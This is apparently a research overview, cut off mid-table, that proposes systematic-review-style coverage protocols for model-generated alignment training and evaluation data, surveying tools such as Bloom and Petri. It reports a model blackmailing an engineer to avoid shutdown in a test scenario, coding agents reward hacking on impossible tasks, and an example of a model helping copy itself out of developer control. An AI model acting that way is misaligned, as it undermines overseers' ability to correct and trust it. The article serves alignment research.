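# Pre-specified coverage protocols for AI-generated training and evaluation data

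## Data written by models and the methods of systematic reviews

A coverage protocol for AI-generated data is a document in which the makers of a dataset state, before they generate anything, what the dataset must contain, how they will write and screen the items, and how they will report gaps. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, now write much of the text that developers use to train and test newer models, partly because the supply of real-world data is running low, as Zhang, Hu and colleagues note in *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026). A model that writes the data also determines which situations, topics and viewpoints appear in it, often without anyone having chosen them.

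Anyone who summarizes the research on a drug faces a related problem, because a careless or self-serving choice of studies can make a poor drug look good. Medical researchers address this with systematic reviews, in which they find, select and combine existing studies using methods they state in advance. Some AI work already uses parts of this method, but as of December 2026 no AI laboratory appears to publish a protocol that combines them, so the full version remains a proposal.

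Coverage means the share of a defined subject that a dataset represents. This share depends on how one divides the subject. For example, a dataset can cover every profession but almost no languages. Anyone reporting coverage therefore needs to state how they divided the subject.

### Training data and evaluation data

Alignment data are examples or documents that teach a model how it should behave, and evaluation data are situations that test whether it does. The same model can write both with nearly the same prompts, so they are easy to confuse.

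In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describe trying to fix a failure in which Claude, acting on its own inside a fictional company, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios that resembled the test, and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on better-reasoned responses to the same kind of scenario reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words) reduced it to about 1%. A set of just 3 million tokens, in which a user faced a dilemma and asked the AI for advice, did as well. The model trained on this advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment of its conduct.

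They warn that training on examples that resemble a test can lower the score without much changing behaviour elsewhere, making the problem harder for developers to detect. A coverage protocol must therefore specify which situations developers use for training and which they hold back for evaluation. The two sets can divide the subject into the same categories, but they must not share items.

### How a model produces a dataset

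The process starts from a specification, a written account of how the model should behave. One example is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which says it plays "a crucial role in our training process". People make the first selection when they decide what the specification covers. *Claude's Constitution* says it is likely to be unclear or even contradictory in places, and a generator (the model that writes candidate items) will have to resolve those places somehow.

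Kutasov and colleagues next generated ideas for scenarios. They gave the model the constitution and a short summary of the behaviour that worried them, then asked it to list relevant principles. The model proposed types of prompt for each principle and a scenario for each type. They left the types "very open ended" so that the model could explore. They used the same branching method for documents, starting with about a hundred types, such as blog posts or podcast transcripts, which the model split into several thousand subtypes.

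*Constitutional adapters* (2026) gives the numbers for one such run. The pipeline drew 40 principles from the constitution, 10 types of situation from each principle and 10 concrete situations from each type, which makes 4,000 scenarios. A single sentence describing an AI "willing to take extreme action to advance its interests" steered the choice of principles. As a result, they concentrated on oversight, honesty and self-interest, although the constitution has 39 sections. This is probably the largest selection in the whole process, and it leaves no rejected principles to inspect, whereas a filter produces discarded items that someone could check.

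The generator then drafts a system prompt (the standing instructions that a business gives the model), a user's message and a response, and usually rewrites all three. Much of the guidance at this stage is about varying the style. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, told Claude to stop opening every system prompt with "You are" and to avoid names such as Chen and Johnson. The last rewrite did the most for quality. In it, a fresh copy of Claude read each response alongside the relevant section of the constitution and revised it to fit. When the team left this step out, misbehaviour on their test rose to 19%. However, the step also made every response depend on one model's interpretation of the constitution.

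Developers then filter the candidates with a critic, a model that accepts, rejects or revises them. The critic scores each item, and the developers keep those above a minimum score. In *Constitutional adapters*, the minimums for advice conversations were 9 out of 10 for alignment with the constitution and 8 out of 10 for realism. The researchers froze these minimums after reading a pilot sample by hand, a small example of pre-specification already in use. They also found that 33.6% of the system prompts opened with the same label, "Deployment context:", and cut such stock phrases to under 1% of records.

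Of the 4,000 scenarios, 1,960 became finished records. According to the paper, the main losses across its constitutional data came from the generator refusing to draft about 10% of the prompts and from filters for named AI products and stock phrases, which removed many more. Its table of the finished datasets gives totals but doesn't break them down by principle. A breakdown matters because refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly. A model refuses to write about some subjects far more often than others, and the subjects it refuses most may be the ones where another model most needs examples.

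The final mix sets the proportions of each kind of data. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a typical case, in which researchers filtered question-and-answer pairs for consistency with a constitution, then mixed them with mathematics and programming problems. The choice of what to keep in the mix also affects how the trained model behaves. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) concerns midtraining, the further training on documents that comes after pretraining and before instruction training. In one experiment, the documents described an invented charter for a clerk who assigns ships' crews to jobs. About half of them contained worked examples, and the rest only discussed the rules. After midtraining on this corpus and a short course of task training, a model followed the charter in 65% of the cases where it conflicted with profit, against 22% for a model that had never seen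 the documents. When the worked examples were removed and the amount of text was held at 50 million tokens, the figure was 37%. This comparison used one pair of models, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but the amount of text is unlikely to explain its direction.

Zhang and colleagues call the general pattern "generate-evaluate-filter-refine". They add that most researchers judge generated data by whether training on it improves a model, and much less often examine the data directly.

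### How a systematic review works

The standard manual for systematic reviews is the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that produces reviews of health research. In its opening chapter, *Starting a review* (2024), Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins define a systematic review as an attempt to answer a specific question by collating all the empirical evidence that fits criteria set in advance. Reviewers begin with the question, which for a treatment usually names a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. For example, they might ask whether a drug prevents more strokes than a placebo in adults with high blood pressure.

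Reviewers then write a protocol, which Cochrane requires for all its reviews. It fixes the scope and methods before the work begins, because reviewers usually know something about the evidence already, and without a protocol that knowledge can influence their decisions. For example, a reviewer who remembers a trial with inconvenient results can find a reasonable-sounding rule that excludes it.

Registration makes the plan visible to outsiders. Pieper and Rombey (2022), in *Where to prospectively register a systematic review*, define it as entering information about a planned review into a database before the review starts. They found five registers open to all authors. The oldest of those dedicated to reviews is PROSPERO, which dates from 2011. A register entry is shorter than a protocol. According to *Registration and protocol*, from the EQUATOR Network, which maintains reporting guidelines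 for health research, the register keeps a permanent public record of the key elements, dates every later amendment, and issues a number linking the entry to the published review. Readers can then compare the plan with the result and ask whether any departure introduced bias.

The next step is to search for as many eligible studies as possible. Lasserson and colleagues tell reviewers not to restrict the search by language or publication status, because researchers publish some findings more readily than others. If trials that favour a drug appear in English-language journals and disappointing trials go unpublished, a search limited to those journals will make the drug look better than it is.

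Inclusion criteria are the written rules that decide what enters the review. Cochrane asks for criteria broad enough to cover the likely variety of studies and narrow enough for the combined answer to be meaningful. Screening applies these rules to the search results. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to judge each study independently, and the team to decide beforehand how it will settle disagreements. Using one screener takes less work but, according to the EQUATOR Network's *Selection Process*, is more likely to miss relevant studies.

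Reviewers assess bias to decide how far to trust the studies that remain. Some bias comes from the studies themselves, for instance when doctors knew which patients were getting the real drug. Reviewers rate each study's risk of bias as low, high or unclear, using criteria they chose in advance. Bias can also come from the review itself, if the search or the screening produced a lopsided set of studies.

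Finally, reviewers account for every record they dropped. The best-known part of the PRISMA reporting guideline (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a flow diagram that shows where records came from, how many there were, and what became of them. *Consensus‐Building Processes for Implementing Perioperative Care Pathways in Common Elective Surgeries*, a review of how hospitals agree on the care that surrounds routine operations, is a typical example. Its searches returned 1,588 results, and removing duplicates left 1,159. The reviewers excluded 1,024 of those on title and abstract, assessed the remaining 135 in full, and included 62 studies.

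Reviewers following the 2020 version of PRISMA are also supposed to report how many records automation tools rejected before any person looked at them. Its companion guideline for searches calls for the number of records from each source, as Rethlefsen and Page explain in *PRISMA 2020 and PRISMA-S* (2022). Medical reviews do not always meet these standards. *PRISMA2020*, a paper on software for drawing PRISMA flow diagrams, cites an assessment in which only half of the reviews included a diagram, and the diagrams were generally of low quality.

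### The main difference

The steps of a systematic review correspond fairly well to those of data generation, although a review selects from existing studies and a generator has no fixed population to select from. The right-hand column below describes practice in the pipelines above.

| Systematic review | Generated data |
|---|---|
| Question | Specification, plus a sentence on the target behaviour |
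| Protocol | Prompts and settings; sometimes score floors frozen after a pilot |
| Registration | No equivalent |
| Search | Scenario ideas from the generator |
| Inclusion criteria | Score floors and banned content |
| Screening by two people | Scoring by a critic, often the same model as the generator |
| Bias assessment | Statistics on how alike the items are |
| Flow diagram | Totals before and after filtering |

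The comparison fits less well in the row for search. If a reviewer misses a trial, another team can find it and point out the omission. Nobody can do the same for a missing scenario, because possible situations are endless and no catalogue lists them. Kutasov and colleagues concede that developers cannot enumerate every scenario in which a model might misbehave. Until someone divides the subject into parts, nobody can calculate what share of it has been covered, because there is no total to measure against.

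Similarity statistics do not show whether a dataset leaves out a topic. *Constitutional adapters* sorted its advice records into 50 clusters by vocabulary. The largest cluster held 5.1% of the records, and there were no near-duplicates. The records clearly differ from one another, but they could differ just as much and still contain nothing on medical advice, for example.

In other respects a developer has an easier job than a reviewer. If no one has run trials in children, the reviewer can only report the gap, whereas a developer who finds a gap can generate more items. A developer can also write the protocol before any items exist. Lasserson and colleagues admit that reviewers often know part of the evidence when they write theirs, because reviews are retrospective. Every pilot run slightly reduces the developer's advantage.

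### An example: 12,000 conversations about honesty

Suppose a developer wants a dataset of 12,000 conversations that teaches a model to be honest. The example is invented. The developer divides the subject in four ways:

- **Setting:** ordinary chat, a coding agent, a computer-use agent that operates a screen and keyboard, or several agents working together.
- **Source of pressure to be dishonest:** the user, the operator (the business that deploys the model), the task itself, or a threat to the model's own position, such as replacement.
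- **Subject area:** medicine, law, personal finance, software, natural science, schoolwork, politics, history, careers or relationships.
- **Language:** English, French, Mandarin, Hindi or Swahili.

Each combination is a cell. The protocol sets a quota of 15 accepted conversations for each of the 4 × 4 × 10 × 5 = 800 cells, which gives the 12,000. In one cell, a coding agent works in French on a personal finance program, and the user is the source of pressure. In a conversation from that cell, the user might ask the agent to report that a tax calculator passes all its tests when two of them fail.

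With quotas, the dataset is finished only when every cell has its 15 conversations. Without them, the developer could reach 12,000 conversations with many English chats about medicine and none from Swahili-speaking teams of agents. The quotas also make the developer's weighting of languages explicit. Setting 15 per cell requires as many conversations in Swahili as in English, and a developer who thinks that is wrong has to write down a different number.

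Filtering makes the quotas harder to meet. If candidates survived at the 49% rate in *Constitutional adapters*, the developer would need about 24,500 of them, an average of 31 per cell. But a cell where the generator often refuses, or where its Swahili is poor, might keep only one candidate in five, so getting 15 conversations would take 75 attempts. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to lower the floor for that cell, merge it with a neighbour, or stop at nine conversations without reporting the shortfall.

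If the methods of systematic reviews also work for data written by models, a protocol would forbid some of this and expose the rest. The questions for each method are whether it still works when the items do not exist until a model writes them, how much money, time and expert attention it requires, and how a developer could comply on paper without closing the gaps.

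## How a model's choices shape the data it writes

When a developer sets no quotas, the generator determines most of what goes into a dataset, and two generators given the same instructions can produce very different datasets. The contents also depend on the wording of the prompt, the material the developer supplies, and which outputs the developer keeps. Researchers can separate the effects of these factors by changing one and holding the rest fixed.

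A generator's tendencies are easiest to see when it gets almost no prompt. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave 16 models openings such as "Actually," or "Let's break this down." and collected 256,000 continuations. Each model family favoured certain subjects. GPT-OSS, a family of downloadable models from OpenAI, wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Meta's Llama models wrote literary text most often, at 9.1%. DeepSeek's models produced religious text 4.6% of the time, and GPT-OSS less than 0.05%.

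These shares don't reflect ability. GPT-OSS almost never wrote about law, yet Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the others on legal benchmarks. The shares also won't carry over directly to a working pipeline, because the researchers left out the formatting that marks text as a chat. With that formatting, the models often produced only a question about what the user wanted to discuss. A developer's prompt normally names a subject, so the practical concern is how much of the remaining content it leaves to the model.

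### Bloom and its seed file

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, writes evaluations, and its makers measured what happens when they swap the model that does the writing. As Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe it, a researcher names a behaviour, such as validating a user's delusions, and the tool works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description of the behaviour, plus any example transcripts, and writes a detailed account of what the test should measure. The later stages reuse this account.
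2. **Ideation.** A model writes the scenarios. Each one sets out the situation, the simulated user, the system prompt, the environment and a way the behaviour might appear.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user, and any software tools, in a conversation with the target (the model under test). The conversation ends when the behaviour appears or the turns run out.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

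The headline result is usually the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

The researcher controls all this through a seed file, which holds the description of the behaviour, the examples, the model for each stage and settings such as conversation length. Gupta and colleagues say that anyone who quotes a Bloom score should cite its seed file. The file resembles a coverage protocol in that a researcher writes it before generation and can publish it. But it fixes how Bloom makes the scenarios without requiring the finished set to contain anything in particular, and two runs from the same file can produce different scenarios.

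One setting in the file, diversity, determines how many of the scenarios are separate ideas. With 50 evaluations and a diversity of 0.2, the model writes 10 scenarios and then makes four altered copies of each. A higher diversity gives more separate ideas, but they could still all take place in the same kind of location, such as a hospital.

Anthropic has since combined Bloom with Petri, its broader testing tool, and in May 2026 it handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). According to its documentation, Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* replaces the diversity setting with a number of base scenarios and a list of named variations. For example, five base scenarios and two variations of each, one that changes an irrelevant detail and one that adds emotional pressure, make 15 evaluations. Researchers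 can also edit the scenarios between stages and add their own, which helps if they notice what is missing.

### Political scenarios from four models

To test the ideation stage, Gupta and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 write 100 short scenarios for detecting political bias. Another model sorted these by topic, question type and political slant, with slant rated on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly Democratic. The team then changed one part of the setup at a time and ran each version three times.

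The political slant of the questions changed when only the model was changed. Grok 4 wrote more questions with a strong Democratic charge than any other model, Kimi K2 wrote significantly more with a conservative charge, and GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral ones. Claude and Grok mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi mostly wrote questions about policy. A developer who generated questions only with GPT-5 would therefore learn little about how a model responds to angry partisans.

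Changing the material the model was given also affected the questions it wrote. When the researchers gave Opus 4.1 web search and pointed it to the two main American parties' websites, its questions became overwhelmingly neutral and focused on policy. This version changed both the prompt and the tool, so the pages may have mattered more than the searching. Adding two charged examples, one from each side, produced more charged questions at both ends of the scale. The effect of reasoning is less clear. According to the main text, the model's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference, but in the appendix, switching reasoning off spread the questions almost perfectly evenly across the spectrum.

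All four generators produced about the same spread of topics, and none produced many questions about culture. This shared gap may be the test's most useful result for coverage. The researchers could see it only because "cultural" was already one of their three types of question.

In the rollout test, the team gave a target model unusual traits through its system prompt, had Opus 4.1 write 50 scenarios for each of three traits, and had four models run conversations from those same scenarios. One trait was "increasing pep", in which the target grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, the target with the trait scored only about 1 point higher than the same model without it. With the other models, the gap was about 6 points. Specifying the scenarios is therefore not enough to control what the data contains. A developer could fill a cell with 15 conversations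 on the right subject, most of which gave the behaviour of interest no real chance to appear.

The settings can also change which target looks worst. In a case study of models that favour their own work when acting as judges, Gupta and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which equals 1 when all rankings agree. W was 0.66 when they varied the number of examples and 0.63 when they varied conversation length, but 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked as the least biased in nearly every version.

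### What Bloom's hand labels check

To check Bloom against human judgment, its makers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean it ranked the transcripts in the same order as the people did), followed by Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Bloom also distinguished models with planted traits from ordinary ones for nine traits out of ten. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much.

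This is decent evidence that the judge scores transcripts sensibly and that the scenarios can bring out a known trait. It is not evidence of coverage, because all 40 transcripts came from Bloom and so could not include any kind of situation that Bloom never writes. A check on variety has the same limit. The model that writes the final report gave higher diversity ratings to sets with a higher diversity setting, so it can apparently recognise repetition, but it had no list of what the sets should have contained. A test of coverage would need such a list from a source outside Bloom, such as real incidents or experts' suggestions, and would count how many of its entries appeared in Bloom's scenarios.

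### Petri's seed instructions

In Petri, researchers choose the situations by writing seed instructions, each describing one situation or behaviour to investigate, and an auditor model builds a conversation around each instruction. Bloom's seed file instead configures a whole evaluation. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 with 111 seed instructions and said that this was too few to explore many unusual cases. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more, bringing the total to 181, with new situations such as collusion between agents and conflicts between professional duties and ethics. The library matters beyond research because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

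The researchers first brainstorm widely, drawing on real incidents, other papers and talks with colleagues. They then draft instructions and drop the ones that seem redundant, unclear or unlikely to reveal much. They try drafts on several models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. This makes sense for a tool meant to find failures, but it probably means the library over-represents situations in which some model has already failed.

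A model's average score for deception depends on how many of the instructions give it an opportunity to deceive, a number Anthropic acknowledges is "largely arbitrary". Doubling the number of such instructions would raise the average without any change in the model. The scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing models on the same set of instructions.

People who use the library may make a further selection from it. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) started with the 181 instructions and removed 32, for reasons that included incompatibility with its setup and content filters. It then drew 50 of the remaining 149 at random to save money. The random draw favours no subject, but content filters block some subjects more than others. Readers can at least see both steps, much as in a PRISMA flow diagram.

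The background material that a developer gives the auditor can matter as much as the instructions. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran Petri on coding agents with four pairings of auditor and target, usually 20 times per condition. They measured reward hacking, in which an agent given an impossible task uses an illegitimate workaround. When the auditor could consult a real codebase for inspiration, the average score in one pairing fell from 4.8 to 1.3 out of 10. Scores rose in all four pairings when the auditor could read transcripts of the target on a related benchmark, and in another pairing the rise was from 1.7 to 6.1.

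When Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the benchmark paper, without the transcripts, most of the increase remained. The increase therefore seems to have come mostly from a better description of the behaviour, not from learning the target's weaknesses from the transcripts. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests, and the increase disappeared when the team framed reward hacking differently. These results would have been hard to predict without a pilot.

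### Comparing the model with the prompt

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of model or the wording of the prompt affects answers more. They described a traveller and asked models to divide probability among 300 American airports as destinations. They compared the answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence between Llama models of three sizes ranged from 0.36 to 0.50. Changing the prompt moved it by 0.13 (adding a description of the traveller) to 0.33 (changing the traveller's age). Across 20 descriptions, the two larger Llama models agreed on the most likely destination only 30% of the time.

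The team's conclusion that the model matters more than the prompt is only partly right. The margins of error for the gap between the two larger Llama models and for the effect of the traveller's age overlap. In the Qwen and Mistral families, the gaps between sizes were 0.14 to 0.28, about as large as the effects of the prompt, though the team tested these families with a single departure airport and did not average over travellers. The conclusion holds best when a developer replaces a large model with a much smaller one, which is a common way to save money.

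Generated data can differ from real data because of the writing task rather than the model. In *Useful Diversity or Hallucinated Variety?*, Ventirozos, Armitage and colleagues (2026) had six models write 118,098 search queries for Autotrader UK, a car marketplace, using nine types of prompt. The generated queries averaged 17.6 words, against 4.8 for real queries on the site. Only 0.9% of the generated queries had two words or fewer, such as "BMW 330i", compared with 47.3% of the real ones. Nine human annotators also wrote 1,214 queries, most of them from descriptions of what a buyer wanted, and only 0.4% of those had two words or fewer. People who have to express a list of requirements tend to write a sentence, so a different model would probably not have closed the gap.

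Prompts that asked for a particular form, such as a fragment or a noun phrase, brought the queries closest to real traffic. With these prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 varied their phrasing much more, three models barely changed, and Qwen3 became more repetitive. The extra variety also came with more errors. The team looked at 927 generated queries that none of their trained search parsers could interpret. Among those from prompts that specified a form, 38% to 42% misstated the original request, usually by dropping a requirement, compared with 28% among those from prompts that specified only a personality.

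### How generated text compares with human text

The best-known evidence that models write similar things comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. It measured similarity with embeddings, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models to the same request averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

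That comparison overstates the sameness, because two answers to the same question always have a good deal in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the data and found that even answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the 0.8 mark. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be more varied, since neither study has a usable set of them. In the new sample, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, a comparison people have made since Heraclitus.

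Schaeffer and colleagues also reworded the request, telling each model that it was a poet who avoids clichés. This nearly tripled one embedding measure of variety, from 43.7 to 120.2, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance. A developer who looked at the embedding measure alone would think the new prompt had made the dataset much more varied.

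Other researchers have compared models with people directly. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, had 12 models answer questions that people had already answered. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026), in *emb-diversity*, compared about 800 essays by people with about 800 by models on the same topics. *SlopBench* (2026) compared models' vocabulary with that of existing collections of human text. Higher numbers mean more variety, and the scales differ from row to row.

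| Study | Kind of variety | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Wording | 89.15 | 79.60 |
| Schaffelder and Gatt | Meaning | 0.971 | 0.951 |
| Su and colleagues | Meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Su and colleagues | Style | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| *SlopBench* | Vocabulary in emails | 101.5 | 107.3 to 149.8 |

The models' writing varied much less in style than the human writing, but hardly less in meaning. Results for word variety conflict. In *SlopBench*, the models used more varied words than the human collections in all 72 comparisons, although differences in length may explain part of that. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people gave the most varied answers when completing sentences, but one setting of Gemini 2.5 gave more varied answers than people did in word association.

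The two studies that measured meaning found small differences between human and model writing, but people and models responded to the same questions or essay topics, so the researchers had already fixed the subjects. A developer who lets the generator propose scenarios needs to know which subjects a model would pick for itself, and the results provide little evidence about that.

Using several generators helps somewhat. Schaffelder and Gatt found that models trained on data from several sources kept a broader range of output than models trained on data from one. But using several generators can't fill a gap they all share, like the missing cultural questions in Bloom's test.

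### Why repeated sampling misses rare cases

Generating more items does not reliably fill the gaps either. Suppose a generator has a 0.001 probability of producing a certain situation in each item. The chance that 1,000 independent items all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The developer needs about 3,000 items for a 95% chance of at least one example. For the same chance of filling a quota of 15, as in the invented honesty dataset, the developer needs about 22,000 items before any filtering.

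A subject usually contains many rare situations. If 200 of them each had a probability of 0.001, they would make up a fifth of what the generator writes, but a dataset of 1,000 items would leave out about 74 of them on average.

The probability here is how often the generator writes about a situation, which may be far from how often the situation comes up in real life. For example, if a set of 1,000 documents followed the pattern of what GPT-OSS writes unprompted, there would be at least a 60% chance that it contained no religious text. Near-copies make it more likely that a set will miss a situation. Fifty independent scenarios would miss a situation with probability 0.02 about 36% of the time. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, 50 evaluations come from only 10 separate ideas, and if those are independent, the chance of missing the situation is about 82%.

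A developer also cannot rely on sampling until the results stabilise. In the airport experiment, the most likely destinations stabilised within a few answers, but rare ones kept appearing. For travellers leaving Atlanta, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model named 15 destinations in a single answer and 43 across 20 answers.

Asking for a rare situation by name works much better than waiting for it to turn up by chance. Petri's seed instructions name one situation at a time, while Simula, a system for generating data, uses a taxonomy. Someone still has to think of the situation or a category that contains it, and developers can overlook large categories. For example, the alignment training for Claude 4 lacked data on agents.

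## How much coverage alignment training needs

Kutasov and colleagues traced Claude 4's blackmail to this missing data on agents, but found that ordinary chat data could mostly fix it. These findings have opposite implications for how many cells a coverage protocol needs. The protocol needs many if a model misbehaves wherever its training has a gap, but most of them would be unnecessary if good examples also teach a model how to act in situations it has never met.

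The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues for broader training data by analogy with image recognition. A network trained on pictures of forks with three and five tines has a fair chance of recognizing a four-tined fork, which lies between the examples. Its chance is worse with a six-tined fork and poor with a two-tined wooden fork lit from an odd angle. Training a chatbot and hoping that it will also behave well when it runs something important is like hoping that the network will recognize the wooden fork. The essay recommends adding decisions that chatbots rarely face, such as whether to help copy the model out of its developer's control when a user argues that this would prevent a disaster. These examples could be sparse, since most training would still go to everyday uses.

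The opposite view is that developers should put their effort into better reasoning in fewer examples, because nobody can list every situation. Which view is right seems to depend on what the developer leaves out, which can be a type of deployment, a subject area or a rule. Researchers have tried most of these omissions, with very different results. On deployment, *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the situations a model meets from the way people deploy it, including the scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act), and argues that alignment work on plain chat models is unlikely to carry over to agents.

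### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

Kutasov and colleagues first considered three explanations for the blackmail: Claude's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills might have led to bad behaviour as a side effect, or the safety training might have had gaps where the model would fall back on habits from pretraining. They now think the gaps were largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was chats without tools, but in the blackmail test the model used tools on its own.

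Part of Kutasov and colleagues' evidence comes from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model makes many attempts and a reward signal reinforces the better ones. Misbehaviour kept falling during RL, which suggests that RL did not cause it. The model also misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model mistook the test for the opening of a dramatic story and continued as an AI in science fiction might, because its safety training had not taught it what else to do.

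The team came closest to filling the gap directly with a small change to the RL environments, the practice settings in which a model earns its rewards. Most of these contained a harmful request and little or no system prompt. The team added descriptions of tools and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' requests alone. None of the tools were useful for the requests, but the model still improved faster on the tests. How much faster is a little unclear, because the article describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial in its introduction, but describes the improvement as small but significant in the section with the data. The team also changed the tools and system prompts together, so nobody can tell which helped more. Still, this kind of coverage takes little work, because a developer with a set of chats can vary whether tools are present without writing new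 requests.

### Transfer from advice and from health

Training on test-like transcripts of good behaviour reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while training on better-reasoned responses reduced it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues got these responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote them, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty. They deleted the instruction before training. The new responses openly weighed the ethics of the situation, whereas the old ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Results were similar when the datasets were cut to exactly 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

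Three million tokens of advice data worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like data, and the benefits generalized further. Training on test-like data did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits, and Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios.

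This result is weak evidence that coverage hardly matters, because the advice data covered the decision in the test quite closely. In each conversation, a user could reach a reasonable goal by violating norms or getting around oversight, and the AI in the blackmail scenario had the same choice. The data left out the setting, in which an AI acts for itself with tools. Covering the right decision also helped little when the answers were mediocre, as shown by the 19% rate without the final rewrite.

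Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested transfer between subjects more directly in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write conversations that each combined one of fifteen traits, such as truthfulness or openness to correction, with one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward. One model received these conversations as 5% of its RL data, and a second was trained with the same amount of computing power on standard data alone. The first did better on 44 of 53 tests from outside the dataset. Its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points, though it did significantly worse on three.

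The team then restricted the 5% to health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When the team instead removed health and science from the 5%, they saw similar gains on health tests. This second result is a bit weaker because the other 95% of the data may have included some health conversations.

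In a further control, more relevant to coverage than the previous two, Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the full set of conversations but replaced the criteria with a reward for general helpfulness and following instructions. The resulting model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the original reward had produced significant gains on seven. Both models were trained on the same situations, so exposure to those situations alone did not produce a measurable gain.

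Some of the original improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The extra refusals don't explain the whole improvement, since the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the team compared only questions that both models answered.

Jagadeesh and colleagues never left out a trait, so their results don't show what happens when a whole kind of behaviour is missing. A model that learns to admit uncertainty about a drug has practised admitting uncertainty, which is fairly close to reporting honestly on some code. The results are still encouraging for a developer who can't cover every subject area.

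### Rules that nobody demonstrated

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* used an invented shipping charter in which seven clauses could decide which crew gets a job. One disqualifies any crew that has already made three trips that week. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses thoroughly, with plans spread evenly over a grid of 36 situations and 68 types of document. For the later fine-tuning, the researchers left out two clauses and trained the model on worked assignments that needed only the other five.

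Models learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, whether or not they were trained on the documents. On the other two clauses, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters) followed the charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. The smaller Gemma 3 27B did so 37% of the time with them and 26% without. Removing the worked examples of these two clauses from the documents reduced the gains. So a developer could fill every cell of a document grid and still have a model that follows some of the rules about half the time.

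A second experiment had a more worrying result. The researchers invented a dialect of Python with eight unusual rules, described all eight in documents, and demonstrated four in fine-tuning. The table shows how often the models used the other four in problems that required them, after different numbers of fine-tuning examples.

| Model | None | 256 examples | 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 47.7% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
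| Gemma 4 31B | 59.6% | 59.2% | 24.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 74.6% | 67.8% | 49.6% |

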